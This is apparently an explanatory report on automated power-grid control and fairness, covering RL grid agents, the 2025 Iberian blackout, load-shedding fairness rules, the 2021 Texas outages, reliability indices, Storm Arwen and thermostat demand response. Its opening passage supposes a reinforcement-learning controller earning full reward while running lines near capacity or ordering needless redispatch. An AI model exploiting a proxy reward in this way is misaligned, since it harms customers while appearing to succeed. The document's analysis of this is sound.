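The simulator treats each customer as part of the demand at a substation. The agent cannot disconnect that demand on purpose, and the episode ends if any of it goes unserved, whether the loss affects one town or the whole country. RL2Grid's constraint on unmet demand likewise records only that a shortfall occurred, so it does not distinguish a hospital from an empty warehouse. A controller that can choose whom to cut off needs a more detailed objective, as discussed in the section on outages.

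The inputs and reward of the most successful agent in Zetto and colleagues' tests were even less related to customers. The agent received only the line loads and earned 1 point for each step that the grid kept running. Agents with more information learned more slowly and did no better.

An agent rewarded only for keeping a simulated grid running could do so for a month and still serve people poorly. Suppose one agent keeps every line below 60% of its capacity and another keeps several at 97%. Both earn 8,064 points, but under the second agent a single failure could black out a region. If it could control power stations, an agent with this reward could also order costly redispatch every evening or shut down wind farms unnecessarily, and customers would pay for both in their bills. It could wear out switches that customers would eventually pay to replace. None of this, nor a harmful voltage,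 would lower its score as long as the simulated grid kept running.

### The Iberian blackout

Voltage problems brought down the grids of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, for as long as 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The automation involved was rule-based, with fixed settings in power plant controls and fixed thresholds in relays. It included no learned controllers of the kind that the competitions test.

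ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate a blackout. The briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across the grid. Operators damped the oscillations partly by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, which pushes up voltage. A controller trained to maximize line margins, the spare capacity on each line, would have earned a higher reward as the voltage rose.

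From 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer's protection tripped near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Other plants disconnected within seconds. Each had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and triggered more disconnections. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for falling frequency and could not stop the collapse.

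The renewable plants were operating at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 10 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 6 units when its output drops to 60 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. A plant in voltage-control mode would absorb more as the voltage rose.

Spanish regulations prescribed the fixed power factor, as both Power Magazine and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) report. The panel found that plants in this mode provided no dynamic voltage control, because the reactive power they absorbed depended on their output and not on the voltage. Plants that followed the rule therefore made the voltage problem worse when they reduced their output. The required ratio was easy to set and check, but meeting it did not keep the voltage steady,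 which is what the grid needed.

The panel attributes the blackout to other factors as well as this rule. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but several absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Their rule required them to match a reference value at least 75% of the time but did not specify how quickly they had to respond. A station could therefore have complied with the rule and still failed to respond during the few critical minutes. Shunt reactors also absorb reactive power, but engineers had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. Some plants also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

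EPRI adds that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other recorded day in 2025. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, so they had an interest in the findings. The panel's technical report does not assign legal responsibility.

Spain updated its procedure on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control the voltage. The head of Spain's solar industry association said full implementation would take several more months, according to Strategic Energy. The panel's final report, published in March 2026, recommends that generators across Europe switch from a fixed power factor to voltage control wherever possible. It also recommends automatic shunt reactors and that Spain keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spanish rules had allowed up to 435 kilovolts, the same level at which some plants could disconnect. According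 to Power Magazine, the panel wants regulators to monitor whether grid rules work and to enforce them with economic incentives and penalties. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

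## Outages: who loses power, who regains it first, and how it is counted

When every other remedy has failed, an operator has to decide whose power to cut. The usual formula minimises the total power cut and weights every megawatt equally, whoever loses it.

### The minimum load-shedding problem

Let *d*ᵢ be the demand at place *i* and *x*ᵢ the amount that the operator cuts there. The minimum load-shedding problem is to

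minimise Σ *x*ᵢ subject to Σ *p*ⱼ = Σ (*d*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ), 0 ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *d*ᵢ and |*f*ₖ| ≤ *F*ₖ for every line *k*

where *p*ⱼ, *f*ₖ and *F*ₖ are station outputs, line flows and line limits, as in optimal power flow. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, report that grid operators routinely use some version of this problem to restore a damaged grid or plan deliberate shutoffs.

Many programs instead put a price on unserved energy, the value of lost load, and minimise total cost:

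Σ *c*ⱼ*p*ⱼ + Σ *V*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The first sum is the cost of generation, and *V*ᵢ is the value of lost load at place *i*. Economists estimate this value by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by calculating how much production an outage stops. Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, assume a value of $2,000 per megawatt-hour, while Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, assume $500,000.

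If *V* is the same everywhere and far above the cost of generation, its exact size hardly affects who loses power, because the cheapest plan is nearly always the one with the least shedding. The size matters more when a company weighs outages against other spending. For example, a second line to a village that would cost £100,000 a year and prevent 20 MWh of unserved energy works out at £5,000 per megawatt-hour, so it is worth building if *V* is £6,000 per megawatt-hour but not if it is £2,000.

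If *V* varies with each customer's willingness to pay, the program protects a household that would pay £20 to avoid an evening without power before one that can afford only £5, even if the second household has a newborn baby. A uniform *V* avoids this, but it gives a kilowatt-hour for an oxygen concentrator the same value as one for a garden light.

### Ways to share a shortage

Suppose districts A and B use 50 MW each, and the operator needs to take 20 MW off an overloaded line. Cutting 1 MW in A takes 1 MW off the line, but cutting 1 MW in B takes off only 0.8 MW, because some of B's power arrives by another route. The plan that sheds the least power in total takes all 20 MW from A, which loses 40% of its supply while B loses nothing. If the operator cuts the same amount *x* from each district, then *x* + 0.8*x* = 20, so each loses 11.1 MW and the total cut is 22.2 MW.

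The price of fairness is the share of total service given up to distribute it more fairly. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, uses this definition. The first plan serves 80 MW and the second 77.8 MW, so the price is (80 − 77.8)/80, or 2.8%. Sundar and colleagues instead divide the extra shedding by the minimum shedding, which gives 2.2/20, or 11%, for the same plans.

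Equal percentages are one of several ideas of fairness. Let *y*ᵢ be the fraction of its demand that place *i* receives. Max-min fairness maximises the lowest *y*ᵢ. In the example, this leads to equal percentages because the operator could give A more power only by giving B less.

Proportional fairness maximises Σ log *y*ᵢ, so raising one district's service from 20% to 40% counts as much as raising another's from 40% to 80%. This rule helps people with poor service, but it still results in larger cuts in A, because cuts there relieve the line more. De Carvalho and colleagues use "proportional" differently, to mean allocations in proportion to demand or installed capacity.

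Vulnerability-weighted fairness gives each place a score *v*ᵢ for how badly an outage would hurt its residents and minimises the largest value of *v*ᵢ(1 − *y*ᵢ). If A's score is twice B's, the rule cuts half as much from A as from B.

| Rule | Cut in A | Cut in B | Total cut | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total shedding | 20 MW | 0 MW | 20 MW | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 15 MW | 6.3 MW | 21.3 MW | 1.6% |
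| Max-min fairness | 11.1 MW | 11.1 MW | 22.2 MW | 2.8% |
| Vulnerability-weighted, A's score twice B's | 7.7 MW | 15.4 MW | 23.1 MW | 3.8% |

All four plans relieve the line by 20 MW. The total cut varies by about 3 MW, but the cut in district A varies by more than 12 MW.

### The price of fairness on test networks

Sundar and colleagues tested fairness rules on a standard 14-node network with ten loads, each representing a group of customers. They generated 9,765 scenarios, each with five damaged lines. They measured equality with Jain's index, (Σ*x*ᵢ)²/(*n*Σ*x*ᵢ²), which equals 1 if all *n* loads lose the same amount and *k*/*n* if *k* of them share the whole loss equally. When they minimized total shedding, the index averaged 0.23, about what it would be if two or three of the ten loads shared all the cuts equally.

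Planners often try to make shedding fairer by giving some customers' losses more weight, but other customers then rank last. When Sundar and colleagues doubled the weight of two loads, those loads' average share of the cuts fell from 16% to 10%, but the cuts moved to other loads and the index rose only to 0.24.

The researchers then added a constraint on equality itself:

(1 − *ε* + *ε*√*n*) × √(Σ*x*ᵢ²) ≤ Σ*x*ᵢ

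This condition allows any plan when *ε* = 0 and only equal cuts when *ε* = 1. Every scenario had a solution up to *ε* = 0.5, but only 634 had one at *ε* = 1. Among the 6,610 scenarios with a solution at every tested level up to 0.9, the total cut rose by at most 142% at *ε* = 0.5 and 402% at *ε* = 0.9. Max-min fairness, applied to the size of the largest cut, increased the total as much as elevenfold. These are worst cases, and a percentage increase can look very large when the minimum cut is very small.

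All these figures concern cuts in megawatts. A cut of 5 MW could black out a small town and barely affect a city, so residents may not regard such cuts as equal. Fang and colleagues instead compare percentages of demand, and limit the Gini coefficient of those percentages, a measure of inequality that is 0 when they are all equal. In their test, also on a 14-node network, the largest generator failed and left 440 MW of capacity for 518 MW of demand. With a loose limit, one node lost almost all its power and most others lost none. The strictest limit spread the cuts widely and added only 1.03 MW to the total cut and 1.27% to the cost.

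Fairness probably added little to the total amount of power cut in this case because the grid lacked generation, so a cut in one place helped almost as much as a cut in another. In Sundar and colleagues' scenarios, the lines were broken, so cuts in the wrong place could do little good.

A rule that rewards equality can require cuts that help nobody. If cuts in district B did not relieve the overloaded line, a rule of equal percentages would still take 20 MW from each district. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, make this criticism of both the Gini coefficient and Jain's index. If one plan gives two households benefits of 2 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 1, a planner who minimises the Gini coefficient chooses the second, which is better for neither household. Max-min fairness does not require such waste, since cutting B would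 not improve service in A.

### Whether planners can compare people's losses

Matt and colleagues study a milder kind of cut, in which a local grid cannot carry all the power from rooftop solar panels and the operator has to tell some households to produce less. They ask what a planner must assume to call one plan fairer than another.

A planner who adds up benefits, or compares the worst-off household with the rest, assumes that benefits can be compared between households. The researchers consider this hard to justify for homes, because an extra kilowatt of exports may matter a great deal to one family and hardly at all to another. They prefer to assume only that each household can compare its own outcomes. Rescaling one household's benefits, for example from pounds to pence, must then leave the ranking of plans unchanged.

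This assumption is too weak to settle much. According to a classic result in the theory of social choice, no continuous rule that treats people alike can rank plans on this basis while meeting two other basic conditions. One is that if everyone does better under one plan, the rule must prefer it. The other is that the ranking of two plans must depend only on how people fare under those two. Matt and colleagues relax the last condition by adding two reference points for each household, a fallback that it can count on and the best it could get if it had the grid to itself. The planner then maximises the smallest value of

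(actual benefit − fallback) / (best possible benefit − fallback)

This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from bargaining theory. It measures each household's gain as a fraction of the most that household could gain, so the planner never has to compare a kilowatt in one home with a kilowatt in another.

The choice of reference points still determines how much each home can export. Suppose two homes can each generate 10 kW, and the grid can accept 6 kW of exports in total. One home is using 2 kW and the other 6 kW. If the fallback is zero generation, each home may generate 7 kW, so they export 5 kW and 1 kW. If the fallback is enough generation to cover the home's own use, each may export half its surplus, so they export 4 kW and 2 kW. Matt and colleagues show that several existing schemes are versions of the same rule with different reference points. They argue that operators should choose these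 points openly and defend their choices.

Refusing to compare losses between homes works better for solar exports than for blackouts. A planner who refuses cannot say that an evening without power is worse for someone on a ventilator than for a neighbour who misses a television programme. Vulnerability-weighted fairness depends on that comparison, and a value of lost load goes further by expressing every loss in money. Many people would accept the comparison in the ventilator case, but a precise score that counts one hour without power in one district as 1.4 hours in another is harder to defend.

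### Taking turns

Where shortages last for months, utilities often rotate the cuts. The utility in Lahore, Pakistan, published schedules for 2018 that grouped supply lines by their losses, which include theft and unpaid bills. During Ramadan, residential areas lost power for 3.5 to 7 hours a day, depending on their group.

These schedules prompted Maqsood, Zhang and Corzine (2018), in *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming*, to look for a better rotation. They assumed that factories prefer a few long outages, because restarting machines is expensive, and that homes prefer frequent short ones, because backup batteries last a few hours. Each zone's cost depended on the number of outages *k* and the length of each, *d*:

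cost = *a*₁*dk* + *a*₂*d* + *a*₃*k*

Factories had a relatively high *a*₃, and homes had a relatively high *a*₂. The researchers simulated 30 zones over 30 days. When the zones took turns losing power for an hour, the total cost was 465,640 units. The optimised schedule reduced it to 360,210, a saving of 22.6%. Maqsood and colleagues give the saving as 29%, which is the difference divided by the lower figure.

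The result shows that equal turns can be wasteful if people differ in the kind of outage they can tolerate. It does not show what residents of Lahore would gain, because the researchers chose the cost coefficients themselves. Those coefficients also determined how outages were distributed. Commercial zones had the highest assumed cost per hour, so the program gave them the fewest outages.

The simulation's fairness rule limited the difference in cost between zones with consecutive numbers, so homes listed next to commercial zones had far fewer outages than homes listed next to factories.

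Even the simple aim of giving every household as much time with power as possible is difficult to compute. Suppose a village can supply 6 kW but its households need 12 kW in total. If five households need 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 kW, the operator can connect the first two for half the day and the other three for the other half. If three households need 4 kW each, the operator can connect only one at a time, so each gets power for a third of the day.

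In *Fairly Wired*, Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi (2025) prove that deciding whether everyone can have power half the time is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They offer a fast approximation for tree-shaped networks. It aims for a leximin allocation, which maximises the shortest connection time, then the second shortest, and so on.

### Who lost power in Texas

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas and raised demand for heating. In the early hours of 15 February, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut demand to keep the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4 million customers had no power at the height of the crisis. *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) reports that utilities normally rotate such cuts, but this order was so large that many left some neighbourhoods without power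 until the crisis ended.

Skibell and Lee obtained figures from Austin's utility for the morning of 16 February. In two postcode areas of East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents, 62% and 77% of customers had no power, compared with 8% in the adjacent downtown area. But some wealthy suburbs had outage rates of 89% to 100%, and there was no statistically significant link between income and outages across the city.

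The utility said it had spared circuits that supply hospitals, emergency call centres and other critical services. A circuit can serve hundreds of customers, so everyone who shares one with a hospital keeps power too. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that these neighbours are "essentially freeloading" and that circuits without critical services tend to have more low-income residents. Local politicians traced the lack of such services in East Austin to the city's history of segregation.

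In the load-shedding formula, this exemption is the constraint *x*ᵢ = 0 for every circuit with a hospital, and it concentrates the cuts on everyone else. Suppose a city uses 1,000 MW, 600 MW of it on exempt circuits, and has to cut 200 MW. The remaining customers lose 50% of their power, instead of 20% if everyone shared the cut.

The exemption for critical facilities does not seem to explain most of the differences in outages across Texas. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah, 2023) compared satellite images of night-time lights during the storm with those from the previous year. Outages affected about 33% of people in the areas with the largest minority populations and 18–19% in predominantly white areas. Having a critical facility reduced an area's odds of an outage by only 16%.

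The role of income is less clear. Between 22% and 24% of people lost power at every level of neighbourhood income. After adjusting for race, location and other factors, Shah found that the odds of an outage rose with income, and that wealthier areas with large minority populations were the most likely to lose power. In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, however, Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) found that outages in Harris County, which includes Houston, were more extensive and lasted longer in low-income areas as well as in minority areas.

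Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Lee and colleagues could not get detailed outage records, so they treated a drop in mobile phone activity as a sign of an outage. But activity also drops when people leave home, and poorer households may have fewer ways to charge a phone. Satellites pass only once a night, and clouds block their view. In Houston, Shah's method missed about a quarter of the places where sensors had recorded an outage.

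The size of the racial gap also depends on the analysis. *Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the satellite work, found a much wider gap. The University of Massachusetts Amherst reported it as an 11% chance of an outage in predominantly white areas and 47% in areas with a high minority share. In the later paper, the estimated effect of race changed substantially when Shah compared areas within the same county, so some of the gap reflects which counties the outages hit. The satellite data also cannot separate deliberate cuts from storm damage. The studies give good evidence that minority areas lost power more often, but they do not establish why.

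Silverstein proposes dividing the grid into smaller circuits, so that a utility can keep a hospital's power on without also supplying thousands of its neighbours, and can rotate the cuts among more people. Smart meters could in principle switch off individual homes, but in 2021 the computer systems behind them could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day, according to Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas.

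### Which repairs come first

After a storm, the order of repairs determines who waits longest. Utilities generally repair the high-voltage backbone first, then the lines that restore the most demand, with priority for hospitals, water treatment and similar services. This reconnects many people quickly but leaves small or remote communities until last. Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, cite recent research that identifies standard restoration procedures as a possible reason disasters hurt vulnerable communities more.

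Mao and colleagues simulated the choice on a 33-node network. Six broken lines split it into seven areas, and ten repair workers had 24 hours to reconnect them. The cheapest plan left one area without any power for 17 hours because it had relatively low demand and no generators of its own. A plan based on max-min fairness reconnected that area earlier and shortened its blackout to 10 hours, but it served 5.8% less total demand and cost 52.4% more.

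The two percentages differ so much because the study prices lost load at $2,000 per megawatt-hour and supplied energy at $73. The results imply that the cheapest plan left about 5 MWh unserved and the max-min plan about 9 MWh. Outages therefore make up most of the cost, and a few more unserved megawatt-hours raise it steeply.

Mao and colleagues also tried fairness rules with a limit on the extra cost. Limits of 25%, 40% and 50% all led to a plan that cost only 8.6% more than the cheapest one.

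| Plan | Service at the worst-served place, in hours of full supply | Loss of total service | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 7 of 24 | – | – |
| Fairness with limited cost | 10 of 24 | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Max-min fairness | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 52.4% |

The first three extra hours for the worst-served place therefore added much less to the total loss of service than the next four. The loss changed in jumps because a crew either repairs a line early or does not. A stronger emphasis on fairness did not always increase the loss. One rule between proportional and max-min fairness raised it by 87.7%. These rules compare the percentage of demand served at each node, while the total loss depends on megawatt-hours, so a gain for a small node can require a large loss elsewhere. When the researchers gave every node the same demand, the total loss no longer fell as the emphasis on fairness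 increased.

An operator can also favour vulnerable people without changing the order of repairs. In one simulated comparison with identical repair schedules, a node with the highest vulnerability score kept its full supply through an evening shortage, while two nodes with the lowest score took more of the cuts. The scores were random numbers from 1 to 5, so the result shows how the method works but not how much it would be likely to help a real town. The simulation also assumed that the operator knew all the damage and repair times at the start.

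In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems*, Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya (2026) drop the assumption that all damage is known. They divide a utility's territory among its crews so that each crew can expect the same share of future failures. If each crew covered the area nearest to it, one might face eight failures while its neighbours had none. Even with equal shares, customers in the countryside may wait longer because crews there have further to drive.

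### How reliability indices count outages

Utilities and regulators usually judge reliability by three averages:

SAIFI = total number of customer interruptions ÷ number of customers served

SAIDI = total customer minutes without power ÷ number of customers served

CAIDI = SAIDI ÷ SAIFI

The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions an average customer has in a year. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the number of minutes an average customer spends without power. The Customer Average Interruption Duration Index (CAIDI) is the average length of an interruption.

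Most regulators leave short interruptions out of these figures. The cut-off is three minutes in Britain and five in IEEE 1366, the standard that most American utilities follow. Many also report the figures without major storms, because one hurricane could hide years of gradual improvement or decline. Under IEEE 1366, a utility takes the logarithm of each day's SAIDI over five years and calculates the mean *α* and standard deviation *β*. Any day with a SAIDI above e^(*α* + 2.5*β*) is a major event day, which the utility reports separately. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, there are about two such days a year.

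There are good reasons for both exclusions, but combined with averaging, they affect which investments look worthwhile. Suppose a fault cuts off a line with 2,000 customers. Engineers drive out and switch 1,600 of them to another line within an hour. The other 400 live beyond the fault and wait three hours for a repair. The company then installs automated switches that reconnect the 1,600 in two minutes.

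| Measure for this fault | Manual switching | Automated switching |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions that count | 2,000 | 400 |
| Customer minutes that count | 168,000 | 72,000 |
| SAIFI | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| SAIDI | 84 minutes | 36 minutes |
| CAIDI | 84 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Wait beyond the fault | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |

The 1,600 customers benefit greatly, so the switches may well be worth buying. But SAIFI falls by 80% and SAIDI by 57% without any improvement for the 400 who wait longest. Because the short outages no longer count, CAIDI more than doubles, although nobody waits longer than before.

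### Britain's incentive scheme and Storm Arwen

Under Britain's Interruptions Incentive Scheme, the regulator Ofgem sets targets for each local network company's customer interruptions and customer minutes lost, which correspond to SAIFI and SAIDI. A company that beats its targets may collect more revenue, and one that misses them must collect less. Both averages have fallen considerably since the scheme began in the early 2000s, partly because of automated switching.

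The scheme gives companies a reason to favour improvements that serve many customers. In the example above, the switches save 96,000 customer minutes each time the line fails. Rebuilding a line to 40 remote farms might spare them a ten-hour outage, which saves only 24,000. Ofgem therefore gives companies a separate allowance to improve supply for the "worst-served customers", who have had at least 12 interruptions from high-voltage faults in three years. The definition depends on the number of interruptions, so a household that loses power once for a week does not qualify.

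Storm Arwen brought down trees and power lines across northern England and Scotland on 26 and 27 November 2021. More than a million customers lost power. About 40,000 were still without it after three days, and nearly 4,000 after a week. Automated switches can route power around a broken line only if another line reaches the customer, and many rural homes are at the end of a single overhead line.

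Companies could exclude a storm from the incentive scheme if it caused at least eight times the usual daily number of high-voltage faults, a threshold that Arwen far exceeded in the worst-hit areas. Including the longest outages would have made little difference to a national average. A week without power for 4,000 customers comes to about 40 million customer minutes, or roughly 1.3 minutes for each of Britain's 30 million customers.

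Ofgem's final report on the storm, published in June 2022, found that some customers had waited unacceptably long for power, information and compensation. The network companies paid almost £30 million in compensation and agreed to a further £10.3 million in redress. Ofgem also let companies apply for extra funding, in the price controls that began in 2023, to carry out the recommendations of the official reviews.

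Companies owe customers compensation for long outages even when a storm is exempt from the incentive scheme. They owe each household more for every further half-day without power, including the last farm on the line. When Storm Arwen hit, the rules capped compensation at £700 per customer, which a household could reach in about a week. The companies agreed to lift the cap for that storm, and Ofgem later raised it to £2,000.

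## Automated control of heating, car charging and traffic signals

A grid operator who is short of power can cut some customers off, or slightly reduce the electricity use of many customers who have agreed to it in advance. The second method is called demand response: changing customers' electricity use to suit the grid. In homes it often works through thermostats, so a program decides how warm or cool the rooms are.

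### How a demand-response programme works

*Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty) describes a typical programme run by Sacramento's public utility. Customers with central air conditioning and a smart thermostat receive up to $50 for enrolling and $25 at the end of each summer. When the utility calls an event on a hot afternoon, the thermostat's manufacturer raises the target temperature, or set point, for up to four hours. Customers who get too hot can override this by turning it back down. The utility may call up to 15 events a summer, though in 2025 it called six, for about 28,000 participants.

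If it called all 15 and each lasted four hours, the $25 annual payment would come to 42 cents an hour. Someone who is at work all afternoon gets the same payment as someone at home with a baby.

Customers could instead choose a special tariff that made electricity 2 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper for most of the summer and 50 cents more expensive during events. Until 2026 the utility recruited only households that were likely to save money on this tariff without changing their habits. At least one customer's bills rose anyway, and the utility took that customer off the tariff.

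### The weight on discomfort

A program that controls heating usually minimises the cost of energy plus a penalty for discomfort:

Σ *p*ₜ*e*ₜ + *w* Σ (*T*\* − *T*ₜ)²

where *p*ₜ is the price of electricity in hour *t*, *e*ₜ is the amount used, *T*\* is the temperature that the resident asked for and *T*ₜ is the actual temperature. The penalty applies only when the home is too cold. The weight *w* converts discomfort into money.

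Suppose that in the block of flats, each degree of cooling during the evening peak saves 6p in a draughty flat and 2p in a sheltered one. If the penalty for the evening is *w* times the square of the shortfall in degrees, the program turns each flat down by its saving per degree divided by 2*w*. With *w* at 1p, the draughty flat is 3°C too cold and the sheltered one 1°C. Raising *w* to 3p reduces the shortfalls to 1°C and a third of a degree. At any common weight, the draughty flat's shortfall is three times as large because each degree of cooling there saves three times as much. To limit both flats to 1°C, the landlord would need a weight of 3p for the draughty flat and 1p for the other. The total saving would then be 8p, compared with 20p when both weights are 1p.

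A utility that changes every thermostat by the same number of degrees avoids using a formula to weigh comfort against power use, but it has still decided that the power saved is worth that change in every home.

*Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models a company that pays many households according to how much power they give up, then sells the combined reductions to the grid. Each household gives up power as long as the payment outweighs the discomfort and trouble. A company that sets prices purely for profit favours households that can adjust easily, and in data from a Norwegian experiment these tended to have higher incomes. In the model, paying more similar prices never helped the less flexible households, but equalising households' net benefits protected them. In a simulation based on the Norwegian data, equalising net benefits raised the total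 benefit to households by 50% and lowered the company's profit by 6.5%.

### How often people override

Overrides are common, but estimates vary. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covers 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019 and reports an override rate of 12.9%. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, which uses data donated by owners of one brand, reports 35%. The events differed in length and severity, so neither figure is a general rate.

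People override larger thermostat changes sooner. According to *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, they override a change of 2°F (1.1°C) after about 30 minutes on average and a change of 8°F (4.4°C) after about 15 minutes.

The effect on the grid is also uncertain. In the 2019 study, the share of the expected power reduction lost to overrides roughly matched the share of customers who overrode. But *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* reports that overrides halved the cooling savings from 403 thermostats in southern California, while reducing the programme's value for reliability by only 10%.

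Few customers leave these programmes. Guidehouse, a consultancy, evaluated the utility Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme in Colorado, and Xcel published the results in its *60-Day Notice* (2022). About 4% of participants left each year, and around 90% of those surveyed expected to stay. In Sacramento, 6% of surveyed participants without the special tariff said they were unlikely to stay. These figures exclude people who refused to join, and Guidehouse found that reluctance to give up control of the thermostat was a barrier to enrolment.

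Utilities can also lower the override rate by removing the people who override. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Automation* that this practice helps explain the low rates that Californian utilities report. In Minnesota, Xcel reserves the right to remove business customers who opt out often, according to One-Stop Efficiency Shop's *Common questions about ecobee3 lite smart thermostats* (2020). A programme manager judged by the override rate would appear to have improved the programme without making any participant's home more comfortable.

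### The Colorado lockout

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, a generating failure occurred in Pueblo, Colorado, during hot weather and heavy air conditioning use. Xcel declared an energy emergency and prevented about 22,000 households from changing their thermostats for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico found the thermostat in his partner's home locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) put enrolment in the programme at roughly 45,600, so the lock may have affected only about half of those enrolled.

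The customers had voluntarily joined AC Rewards, which let Xcel adjust their thermostats on hot days in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. Customers could normally override the adjustment, but not during an energy emergency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022). Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that customers had agreed to give up some control, and that this was the first time in the programme's six years that Xcel had locked their thermostats.

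Talarico said he had no idea that the company could lock the thermostat. Customers had been able to override events for six years, so they had little reason to expect a lock. In 2020, Guidehouse had already found that more than half of newly enrolled customers expected Xcel to adjust their thermostats by two or three degrees Fahrenheit, when it was adjusting them by four. Guidehouse recommended clearer marketing, but also marketing that would "promote customer control of devices". GreaterGrid, an enrolment site for Xcel's programme in Minnesota, offers customers "complete control" and the right to "opt out of any event, any time".

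It is unclear how many people left because of the lockout. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports how many participants joined in the first nine months of the year (more than 6,300) but not how many left.

### The operators' case

Romine called the event "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful. The argument is that a little discomfort in many homes can replace severe discomfort in a few. A central air conditioner may draw 3 kW, and Bourg and colleagues report that participants in earlier Californian programmes reduced their demand by an average of 0.54 kW each. At that rate, 22,000 homes would free about 12 megawatts. An operator using a rolling blackout would have to cut off about 4,000 homes, each using 3 kW, to free the same amount, and those homes would lose their lights and refrigerators as well as their cooling.

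Demand response can also lower bills. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that utilities maintain expensive power stations that sit idle for most of the year and run only at peak times. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that pooled household resources can serve peak demand for $43 per kW a year, 38% less than large batteries and 57% less than gas-fired power stations built for peaks.

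This is a strong case for having such programmes, including for people who never join, since a blackout could affect them too, but it is a weaker case for locking thermostats. Blocking overrides saves only the power that customers would have used by overriding, and the customers most likely to override include those whom the heat affects worst. A utility could exempt homes with medical needs or unlock any thermostat once the room reaches a set temperature. Guidehouse had suggested that Xcel consider a temperature threshold, and Xcel said in April 2022 that it would analyse the question.

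### Whether an override reveals a preference

Even if an operator treats each override as a complaint, a completed event is weak evidence of consent, because participants may not know it happened. In Guidehouse's survey, only 44% of respondents knew just after an event that one had taken place, and 44% of those said they had opted out. Out of 100 participants, then, about 19 opted out, 25 knew about the event and accepted it, and 56 did not know about it. Fewer than a third of those who stayed in the event had knowingly accepted it.

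Someone who does not notice a change may be out or comfortable, and so lose nothing. But they may also not use the app, which was the only source of advance notice in Colorado, or be an older person who does not feel the heat until it is dangerous. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, found that 63% of 1,263 Californian households kept the factory schedules with little variation in temperature, and apparently did not revisit their settings after installation. A controller that treats those settings as the household's preferences may be learning the manufacturer's choices instead.

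Overrides are better evidence than silence, but still imperfect. The 2019 study found that people who often adjust their thermostats override more, so some overrides may be habit. Bourg and colleagues note that a smart-home system can trigger an override without anybody touching the thermostat. They also found that people who opted out tended to choose a temperature about a degree beyond their original setting, which suggests they wanted quick relief rather than a permanently cooler home. Reports of discomfort also need careful interpretation. In Guidehouse's survey, 13 of 83 people asked on a day without an event thought there had been one.

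Assuming that households consent because they don't object can shift the burden onto particular households. Sacramento's utility wanted a steady reduction throughout each event, so in one 2025 test it sorted customers by their savings in past events. Those who had stopped saving after two hours got a two-hour event, while those who had saved throughout remained eligible for the full three hours. This is efficient, and many in the second group may have been out, but anyone who had put up with the heat or could not work the thermostat would also be eligible for the longer event.

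### Charging cars

Electric cars look easier to manage, because most are parked all night and need only a few hours of charging. A program can choose each car's charging power *x*ᵢₜ to

minimise the highest total load in any hour, subject to Σ *x*ᵢₜ ≥ *E*ᵢ before car *i* leaves

where *E*ᵢ is the energy that the car needs, and the sum covers the hours before its departure. The objective is a flat load curve. The driver's purpose, a car that is ready when needed, enters only through the constraint.

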